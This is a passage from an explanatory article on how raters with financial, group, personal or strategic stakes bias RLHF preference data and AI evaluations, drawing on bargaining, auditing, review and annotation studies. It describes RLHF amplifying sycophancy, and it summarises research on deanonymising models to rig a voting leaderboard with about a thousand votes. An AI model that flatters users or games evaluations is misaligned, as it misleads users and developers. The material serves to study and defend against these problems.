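# When human feedback raters have a stake in the outcome being judged

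## What does it mean for a rater to have a stake?

Companies that build AI assistants rely on raters, people who judge which answers are good. The term also covers people who judge posts on a social network or the corrective notes that users attach to them. Some raters are paid, some volunteer, and some are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up. A rater has a stake when they gain or lose something depending on the verdict. For example, a drug company employee has a stake when comparing two answers about the side effects of the company's drug, as does a user who asks an assistant whether they behaved badly and then grades the reply.

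A rater's stake in the outcome matters because bias in the ratings can carry over to the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce the answers that raters are predicted to prefer.

### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The developer gives it a prompt, collects two answers and asks a rater to pick the better one. Raters commonly use either a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF. Developers generally reduce either rating to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be poor or incorrect. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce this preference data for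 the most popular models. Companies also collect choices from users during everyday use, and AI models supply a share of the feedback that outsiders do not know.

Next the developer trains a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

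P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It stays the same if every answer's score rises by ten points, as Lambert points out in *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling* when deriving the training rule. That rule minimises −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the whole dataset, to make the predicted probability of the answers people chose as high as possible. If a share p of raters prefers A, the score gap that fits is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when raters split evenly, 0.41 when 60% prefer A, and 2.20 when 90% do.

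In the last step, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant near its starting point. In the idealised case, each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/λ), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one, where λ is the strength of the penalty. A small reward gap can change the odds a lot. If λ is 0.1, for example, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58.

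Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training at this step makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with that exponential weight among the starting model's answers. The change is small if the starting model almost always or almost never shows the trait. This kind of optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but cannot create one, so they look for the bias's origin in the raters' choices.

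The formula has no term for who the rater was or what they wanted. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind RLHF: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. A stake can undermine the last two. It can also give the rater a preference about something other than the answer's quality, while all three assumptions still appear to hold.

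### Four kinds of stake

The most obvious stake is money. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a study by Messick and Sentis in which participants decided how much to pay someone for ten hours of work when another person had earned $25 for seven. Participants who imagined that they had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, while those told that somebody else had done so said $30.29.

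Group identity or culture can do the same without any payment. The same article describes Hastorf and Cantril's study of a contentious football game between Princeton and Dartmouth, in which students from both universities counted the infractions. Students from each university counted more infractions by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did.

A first-party rater, unlike an outsider judging the same text, has a stake in the answer because it concerns their own conduct or reputation. Preference data may contain many first-party raters, since the person who writes the prompt often also picks the winning answer. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether different people should do these two jobs to avoid sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them. However, a long conversation can only continue in real time if the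 person writing the prompts also chooses between the replies.

Finally, a rater may want to influence the system. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of labellers who misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour. Such a rater cares about how the finished model will answer everybody else, and may be indifferent to the two answers on the screen.

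These kinds of stake overlap in practice. A campaigner who rates answers about their own cause may have a salary, a group and a reputation that depend on the result, and may also want to shape the model.

### A stake can bend a sincere judgment

Raters with a stake often judge in their own favor without lying. The standard evidence comes from bargaining experiments that the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran with colleagues in the 1990s. Those experiments followed work by Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), who found in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favored their own side, and that the size of this bias predicted how long a costly strike lasted.

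The later experiments used a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two participants, one playing each party, read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had read them too. Each then guessed what a real judge had awarded and wrote down what a fair settlement would be. They had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees mounting every five minutes, and if they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Accurate guesses earned a reward, so participants had a financial reason not to shade their guesses towards their own side. Plaintiffs' guesses were nevertheless almost twice as high as defendants', on average.

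A 1995 version, described in Autor's (2006) lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, varied when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, while others read the file and made their guesses first. The researchers reasoned that people find it easier to take in evidence one-sidedly than to revise a fair estimate they have already made. Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached agreement less often.

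The size of that effect is unsettled. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a substantially smaller difference in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to a model with no effect, but they still count the replication as a success. In their data, one-sided weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of role's influence on settlement.

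Other designs reproduce the gap in beliefs, which matters most for raters. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who were randomly assigned to argue one side of a mock Supreme Court case or to judge it. Most had their role for no more than about 40 minutes. Over half of those arguing for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than a fifth of those arguing for the other side. The student judges fell in between.

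Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, went further in separating what people believe from what they claim for tactical reasons. Participants acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company, then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, with a bonus for landing close to a panel of experts. The experts valued the company at $14 million, while sellers' agents privately put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, showed the bias too. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the experts.

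All these people were judging lawsuits and companies, and most were students, so the numbers do not carry over to ratings of AI answers. The more basic finding still applies, which is that honesty and a reason to be accurate were not enough to prevent biased judgments.

### Three routes from a stake to a skewed result

These experiments document motivated judgment, in which a rater's sincere verdict drifts towards what suits the rater. (Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias", because the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a motive.) In strategic misreporting, the rater believes A is better but deliberately picks B to change the outcome. Selection can skew the result even when no one's judgment is distorted. It arises when raters choose what to rate or whether to take part, and those who take part differ from those who don't. Suppose 60% of users prefer A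 and the rest prefer B, everyone who votes is honest, and those who prefer B are twice as likely to vote. A then gets 43% of the votes.

A developer looking only at the labels could see the same figures in all three cases. The repairs are quite different, though.

Appeals to fairness do poorly against motivated judgment. Spamann reminded some students to answer as neutral observers and detected no effect. Babcock and Loewenstein found that telling people about the bias did not shrink it either; participants expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune. Making people list the weaknesses in their own case before they guessed worked better. In a study by Babcock and colleagues of 49 pairs of business students, the average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to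 4%. The researchers also told participants which way disputants usually err, so some of the change may come from participants adjusting their guesses to correct for that.

Blinding acts earlier, by withholding the information that would tell raters which verdict benefits them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively, and both methods fit that explanation.

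None of this would change the vote of a strategic rater, who already knows B's weaknesses and votes for it anyway. Blinding helps only if the rater cannot tell from the answers themselves which one serves their purpose. The remedy has to change what a false report can achieve, for instance through a strategyproof method, under which no rater can gain by misreporting.

Dealing with selection requires control over who rates what, by assigning items at random, recruiting people who would not have come forward, or giving more weight to under-represented groups. Selection also makes the evidence on the other routes harder to interpret. Practising lawyers predict wins for their own side, but Spamann notes that lawyers also choose which side to work for, and some may have joined the side they already thought was right. Randomly assigning roles removes that doubt, but data from a live platform generally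 cannot, because people there choose what to rate. Some platforms instead look at the pattern of votes, using bridging algorithms that reward approval from people who usually disagree.

### Why more raters do not cure a shared bias

Developers commonly deal with unreliable raters by hiring more of them. Whether this works depends on what kind of error the raters make. If 60 per cent of disinterested raters prefer answer A to answer B, replacing a fifth of the pool with people who guess at random lowers A's share to 58 per cent on average, and a large enough sample will still tend to favour A. If the replacements instead have a stake in B and always pick it, A's share falls to 48 per cent, and hiring more raters in the same proportions makes it more likely that B wins.

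| Pool of raters | Share choosing A | Reward gap, A minus B | Odds of A over B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disinterested | 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| A fifth guess at random | 58% | 0.32 | 25 to 1 |
| A fifth always pick B | 48% | −0.08 | 1 to 2.2 |

In both mixed pools, the disinterested four-fifths contribute 0.8 × 60 = 48 points to A's share. The guessers add 10, and the raters with a stake add none. The last column assumes a starting model that gives A and B equally often and, as before, λ = 0.1. Guessing weakens A's lead, and hiring more people from the same pool won't bring it back to 0.41. But guessing can only pull the result towards an even split, whereas a fixed preference for B can reverse the ranking, as it does here.

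Adding raters helps with the guessers. If 101 people from that pool vote, B wins by chance about one time in twenty, and with 1,001 it almost never wins. In the pool with a stake, adding raters makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking. A still wins about a third of the time with 101 voters, because small samples vary a lot, but it almost never wins with 10,001.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) put this in general form in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction f of ratings shifts by an amount δ, the pooled share moves from p to p + fδ. In the example, f is 0.2 and δ is −0.6, which gives the twelve-point drop. The size of the drop doesn't depend on the number of raters. They write about raters working under distress, and they present that effect as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in real RLHF data, but the algebra holds for any bias that raters share.

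They add that raters who work for the same vendor under the same conditions may err together. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, they calculate that 1,000 raters carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation does not shift the pooled share any further, but it makes it a far less precise estimate than the number of raters suggests.

The share of partial raters needed to flip the order depends on how close the contest was. If 60% of disinterested raters prefer A, it takes just over a sixth of the pool, compared with more than 44% if 90% of them prefer A. A small interested group has the most power over near-ties, and many of the comparisons people care about, such as those on political or personal questions, are probably near-ties.

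Experiments with artificial errors suggest the same thing. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped "chosen" and "rejected" labels and retrained two reward models. Halving the average reward margin required swapping about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. If a fifth of raters guessed at random, the effect would be equivalent to swapping 10%. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated different kinds of rater error and tested a model that predicts human ratings from the scores of several AI judges. The model performed reasonably well when errors were random, but worse when raters were consistently too generous or too harsh. Neither study involved people with a real stake.

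Quality checks may not catch raters who have a stake. Developers can screen out raters who contradict themselves, and when Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who always favours the same side is perfectly consistent, so this kind of filter would keep them and remove those who guess, even though guessing does less damage.

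### Why a stake is not grounds for exclusion

Removing every rater with a stake would often remove the people who know most about the matter. Someone with a chronic illness may spot dangerous advice that a healthy rater finds reassuring, and the target of a slur may recognise it in a form that others read as harmless.

The worked example treated the 60% as correct and the fixed fifth as a distortion. Suppose instead that answer A contains a mistake that only that fifth can recognize, because they have suffered from it. The labels would still be 48% for A and the reward gap would be the same, but the interested raters would be right and the disinterested majority mistaken. Nobody can distinguish the two situations from the votes alone. Doing so takes outside evidence, such as the reasons raters give or a check of the answer against the facts.

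Whether a rater's stake is a problem also depends on what the rating is for. Participants in the lawsuit experiment were estimating a number that a judge had already written down, so their interest in it could only bias their estimates. Many ratings of AI systems have no such number. Kleine Buening and colleagues define the goal of training as the average benefit to the labellers themselves, assuming that the labellers represent the population the model will serve. Under that definition everyone has a stake, and the stakes are what the developer is trying to measure. False reports are still a problem, but having something to gain is normal for anyone the model affects. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists whether disagreement among raters is noise or signal as an open question, and the answer probably varies by task.

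Excluding raters who have a stake is also a form of selection. A company that wants ratings of answers about delivery drivers' rights could leave out the drivers because they benefit from a generous reading of the law, but the customers who remain also have a stake, since they benefit from cheap deliveries.

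## How does money change raters' verdicts?

A developer that keeps raters who have a stake in the outcome can still change what those raters stand to gain. The strongest evidence that this works comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year randomised trial on the private auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

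### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports, but regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

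The trial covered 473 plants. About half stayed with the old system and the rest moved to a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
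- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so that reported pollution could be compared with actual pollution in both groups. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. On their repeat visits, the colleges found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from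 accurate reports.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), and the same firm told the truth more often when the plant wasn't paying. The difference between the systems therefore wasn't just a result of the new one attracting more honest auditors.

The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat visits, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. With repeat visits alone, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Duflo and colleagues also report non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

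Some of the false reports that the reform prevented probably came from skipped work rather than favouritism. Auditors under the old system also reported too few very low readings, which no plant would want to hide. Many seem to have written down a figure just inside the limit without measuring anything. False reports continued under the new system, where auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the repeat visits found 14% there.

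The larger obstacle to copying this for AI ratings is that some ratings can't be checked against a fresh measurement. The colleges could measure the pollution again, and a developer can similarly check whether code runs or a date is right, but there is no equivalent check for which of two condolence messages is better.

### Competitors as judges

The auditors in Gujarat gained by pleasing the firm they judged, but a judge can also gain from someone else's failure, as scientists do when they review a rival's paper. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing tested this in 2016 with a game in which 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to exhibitions. *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, describes the design. In each round, every participant scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, and high-scoring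 pictures were displayed and earned their makers money. In one version, each displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the other, the successful artists split the reward, so reviewers whose own pictures were displayed earned more if they kept rivals out.

With a shared reward, some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures competing for the same exhibition as their own, and reviewers agreed with each other less. The researchers asked 620 outsiders to rate the pictures independently. Judging by those ratings, competition led reviewers to reject many more good pictures, though they accepted more poor ones without it. Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative over time.

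The reviews were double-blind, so reviewers and artists didn't know each other's names. That didn't help much, because reviewers knew which exhibition a picture was competing for, and that was enough to work out whether a low score would benefit them. Blinding has to hide whatever gives reviewers a stake, which often isn't a name. RealKM's *Brain power* (2016) reports that the researchers proposed reducing the stake instead, for example through scientific careers that tolerate early failure.

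A reviewer can have this kind of stake without making anything themselves. In an experiment in *Conflict of Interest in Third-Party Reviews*, a reviewer assessed one firm's product but could also profit from that firm's rival. The reviewer's reports were biased, which led the assessed firm to underinvest.

Outside the laboratory, it's hard to tell an interested review from an honest one, because fakes are written to look real. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, got around this by comparing two travel websites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. Faking a review on Expedia therefore cost money and left a credit card record. If hotels with more to gain from fakes do better on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia than other hotels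 do, fakes are a likely reason.

They expected small independent owners to cheat most, because a large chain has more reputation to lose if caught. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner gets seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel there had 120 reviews, 37 of them with five stars. They also estimated that a hotel next door to an independent with a small owner gets six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no neighbour, which is a fifth of the average hotel's 30 one- and two-star reviews. These estimates assume that users of the two sites don't differ in how much they like independent hotels, and the method can't identify individual fake reviews.

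Selection, as well as misreporting, biased the hotel reviews. On a site open to everyone, the people with the most to gain are the most likely to post a review, and they can post more than one. Requiring a booking keeps most of them out, but it also excludes honest guests who booked elsewhere.

### Three ways to pay an AI rater

Most people who rate AI answers for money have no obvious reason to care which answer wins, but they do care how long the job takes. A rater paid a fixed fee per comparison earns more per hour by skimming. One who stops reading altogether is just guessing, like the guesser in the earlier example, and those votes move the result towards an even split.

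A company may pay raters more when their choices match a reference answer. This bonus gives them a reason to pick the answer they think the company expects, even when they disagree with that answer.

A rater's livelihood may also depend on which output wins. A translator comparing a human translation with a machine one might want the human to win, regardless of the pay for the comparison. Evaluators can also have a financial stake in the verdict if they are paid for each fault they find in a model or hope for further contracts from its developer.

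Economists have studied the first problem, hidden effort, in the most detail, using principal-agent models. One party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to do work whose quality it can't see, and must write a contract that makes careful work worthwhile. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the principal is the AI company and the agent is a rater. The rater reads a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The company sees the rater's choices but not η. Each increase in η takes at least as much extra effort as the last equal increase, so the rater picks the η that best balances expected pay against effort.

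It could have an expert redo some of the comparisons and count how often the two agree. Suppose a careful rater would pick answer A with probability p, and the expert would do so with probability q. The model then gives

P(rater and expert agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

When a comparison is close, p and q are both near 1/2 and the last term is almost zero. If both are 0.6, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%, so telling them apart takes many checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the best possible error rates for four real preference datasets. In three of them, where most comparisons were close, a company would need between about 100 and 500 checks to judge a single rater reasonably well. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, that many checks would take so much expert time that the company might as well pay the experts to do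 the rating.

One way to measure a rater's care is to show them some of the same comparisons twice and count how often their choices match. Even a careful rater will occasionally change their mind. If this happens 1% of the time, a fully careful rater matches on 99% of the repeats, while one who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons and is careful on the rest matches on about 89%. This method needs no expert and works whether or not other people share the rater's taste.

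This check assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass easily without reading either one. A rater with a stake who always favours the same side will also pass, as with the consistency filter described earlier.

### What a bonus can achieve

Once the company has some measure of quality, it can tie pay to it. One simple contract pays a base rate plus a bonus if the rater passes enough checks. Another pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared both with an ideal in which the company sees η directly. They proved that as the number of checks n grows, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in line with 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract and 1/n under proportional pay. No contract can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n. If the formulas held exactly at those sizes, going from 100 checks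 to 10,000 would cut the loss about 14-fold with the bonus and 100-fold with proportional pay.

The bonus does worse because raters adjust their effort to it. Someone who expects to pass comfortably can relax a little and still pass, so raters drift towards the pass mark, where an unlucky run of checks can cost them the bonus. In the model, people are assumed to dislike this risk, so the company has to pay them extra for bearing it. If raters cared only about their average pay, the number of checks would make no difference.

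These are proofs about a model of a rater. The researchers used real preference datasets only to estimate how close the comparisons were, and they tested the contracts in simulations that assumed formulas for how people value money and effort.

In a companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited people and studied bonuses that depend on "golden questions", which are comparisons with a known answer mixed in among the ordinary ones. They extended the result about pass-or-fail bonuses to a wider class of quality measures and drew two practical rules from the theory. A golden question should have a clear answer, because a wrong choice on a close call doesn't prove that the rater was careless. It should also look like the other questions, or raters will save their effort for the ones that affect their bonus. To find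 suitable questions, they selected the comparisons about which an existing reward model was most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label in over 90% of the top tenth of comparisons ranked by confidence.

They then hired 90 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to pick the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were golden questions. Half the participants saw these with an added line telling them which answer to choose, while for the other half they looked like the rest. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting both golden questions right.

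| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, both right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better. But each person answered only seven other questions, so a gap of 11 points is less than one question per person, and the gaps for the two kinds of golden question differ by about a third of a question. The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because there was no group without one. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the disguised questions influenced behaviour more strongly, but the results would look the same if those questions were just better at detecting careless raters.

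### Paying for agreement rewards conformity

In the theory above, raters choose how hard to work and then answer honestly. A real rater can also try to predict what the expert would say. The table below shows how often three kinds of rater would pass a check, based on the formulas in *How Humans Help LLMs*. One of them, the conforming rater, is not in the paper's model. This rater ignores their own opinion and always picks the answer the expert is more likely to choose.

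| Check | Careful and honest | Coin-flipper | Conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear comparison (both would pick A 90% of the time) | 82% | 50% | 90% |
| Expert, close comparison (both 60%) | 52% | 50% | 60% |
| Expert, opposite views (rater 20%, expert 90%) | 26% | 50% | 90% |
| Same comparison shown twice | 99% | 50% | 100% |

When the rater and the expert have opposite views, honest effort is the worst of the three strategies. The term (p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) is negative, so the more carefully the rater reads, the less often they agree with the expert and the less they earn. Liu, Wang and colleagues reasonably consider it unlikely that a rater and an expert would disagree on most comparisons. But they could easily disagree on most comparisons about one subject, such as a dialect only the rater speaks or a disability only the rater has. A rater paid a bonus for agreement would then learn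 to suppress the judgments the company might have hired them to contribute.

Golden questions with clear answers may still add to the pressure to conform, even though hardly anyone disagrees about those answers. They are good at catching carelessness because they look like ordinary questions, but a rater who can't tell which questions count has a reason to give the expected answer to all of them, including the contested ones. Where the answer key comes from a reward model, the expected answer partly reflects what earlier raters preferred.

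Checking raters by showing them the same comparison twice puts much less pressure on their opinions than an agreement bonus does, since each rater is checked against their own answer. Other researchers have designed payment rules meant to reward raters for reporting their true preferences. How much any of this matters in practice is unknown, because no one has measured how far agreement bonuses push the raters who produce preference data towards the expected answer.

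### Graders whose work AI might replace

Developers increasingly test AI on professional work, and the people best able to judge that work are often those who do it for a living. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which AI models produce work such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks for tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison.

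A grader who worries about their job has a reason to prefer the human's work, while a consultant who helps firms adopt AI might prefer the model's. To guard against such bias, OpenAI showed graders the work without labels and removed model names from the filenames. It left style and content unchanged so that graders would judge the work as the model produced it, and it acknowledges that they may sometimes have guessed the source. For example, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

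The results were close enough for a modest bias to matter. The best model in the 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. If one grader in ten had recognised the AI's work every time and always voted against it, the model would have matched or beaten the expert in about 53% of the other graders' comparisons. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published 71% agreement rate between graders wouldn't rule it out, and a bias that they all shared would raise that rate.

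Authorship labels can change verdicts even for people with no job at risk. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people to judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau against versions by GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones and some saw the labels swapped. Believing that a human wrote a passage raised its rating by 13.7 percentage points. AI models acting as judges showed a bias of 34.3 points in the same direction, so replacing human graders with AI would not remove the bias. The study measures a general preference for human work and doesn't show whether a threat to a rater's livelihood would add to it.

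*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who see pictures without labels tend to attribute the ones they like to humans, whatever the real source. This makes it hard to test blinding by asking graders afterwards which piece came from the AI. A grader who names the piece they marked down may have recognised it as the AI's and punished it, or may have disliked it first and then assumed that a machine made it.

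A better test would randomly label the same pieces of work as human or AI and show them to people in the threatened occupation and to equally qualified people outside it. If the label changed the first group's verdicts more, the difference would be an estimate of the effect of having a job at stake. GDPval reports no comparison with labelled work, and no one has published such an estimate for AI grading. An even simpler test would give some raters a bonus whenever a particular model wins and compare their choices with those of raters on a flat fee, but that experiment is missing too. For now, any figure for the effect of a financial stake on AI ratings is a guess based on evidence about auditors, artists and hotels.

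### Leaderboards that anyone can vote on

Public leaderboards are more like TripAdvisor than GDPval. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. A high rank is good publicity, and an open website does not by itself stop employees of the companies whose models are ranked from voting.

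The site hides the models' names until after the vote, which works only if voters can't recognise the models from their answers. In 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that an attacker could identify which model wrote an answer with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation of the site without defences, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change a model's position. They worked with the site's developers to make such attacks more expensive. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote and detection of suspicious users, and the developers were adding logins and further tests to screen out bots.

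These defences make it harder to cast a vote, as Expedia's booking requirement did. They do less about a few hundred employees who each vote once and honestly, but prefer the style of the model they work on every day. The simulation shows what an attacker could do, but nobody has published a count of how many votes on the real site come from people with a stake in the ranking.

### Does disclosure help?

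A common remedy for financial stakes is to make people declare them. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines require people who endorse a product online to disclose any material connection to its maker, as Mayzlin and colleagues note. Readers who know about the connection can discount the praise.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how advisers' pay affects their advice. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar at closer range. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Those who earned more from high estimates gave higher figures, and went higher still when they had to disclose how they were paid. Estimators who learned of this incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up further from the truth than estimators who knew nothing about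 the advisers' pay. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or because they feel that a warning entitles them to.

Disclosure is even weaker if nobody acts on it, which would be the default in RLHF because the reward model doesn't take into account who the rater was. To use the information, the developer could give the same comparisons to raters without a stake and measure the difference, as the engineering colleges did when they repeated the auditors' readings. This would at least replace the estimators' guesswork with a measurement, but it wouldn't show which group is right unless the correct answer could be checked, as it could be by counting the coins in the jar.

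Raters who expect a discount might exaggerate as the advisers did. How much they could exaggerate depends partly on the rating format. An eight-point scale lets them report a slight preference as a strong one, which they can't do when they only choose between two answers.

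## Do identity and culture bias raters or inform them?

A developer can change what raters earn but not their ethnicity, age or nationality, and it may not want to remove the influence of these traits. Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about an ethnic minority, and raters from that minority call it offensive far more often than other raters do. They may know something the others don't, such as that a phrase in the joke is an old insult. Or both groups may understand the joke equally well but have different values about how much such jokes matter. Or the minority raters may be protecting their group's standing, and would object to anything unflattering about it, fair or not. The same explanations apply to the majority raters, who may have their own reasons for letting the joke pass.

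If raters disagree because only some of them know what a phrase means, the disagreement should shrink once somebody explains it to the others. Raters who know a group's language should also sometimes be more lenient than outsiders, because they will recognise harmless expressions that outsiders take for insults. If raters disagree because their values differ, the disagreement should remain after the explanation, and their answers to questions about their attitudes should predict their verdicts better than group membership does. Raters who are defending their group should be stricter when it is the target than when another group is, and the difference should be larger when the verdict has consequences for their group. Swapping the target in the same sentence would test this, but the same words can be a worse insult to one group than to another, so people who belong to neither group should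 rate both versions too.

Most studies collect little of this evidence. They compare the average ratings of different groups, and a difference in averages fits all three explanations.

### Attitudes predict more than race

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured raters' beliefs as well as their identities. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. Participants also completed questionnaires about their attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

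On the anti-Black posts, people who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs gave lower ratings for offensiveness (a correlation of −0.51) and racism (−0.57). Race mattered much less. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations, and their ratings of racism did not differ significantly. Based on the squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, and race accounts for about 1% in a sample that was 13% Black.

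This fits a difference in values, but some of the posts express opinions that the scale also measures. One post played down anti-Black racism, and another asked why there was no white history month. People who deny racial inequality in a questionnaire are unlikely to call a post racist for denying it, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same opinion twice. The scale also can't separate values from self-protection, since a white rater may deny inequality partly to defend white people's standing.

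Sap and colleagues expected white raters to find the posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

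### When the rater's own group is the subject

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether belonging to the group under discussion changes a rater's judgment. They set up three separate pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

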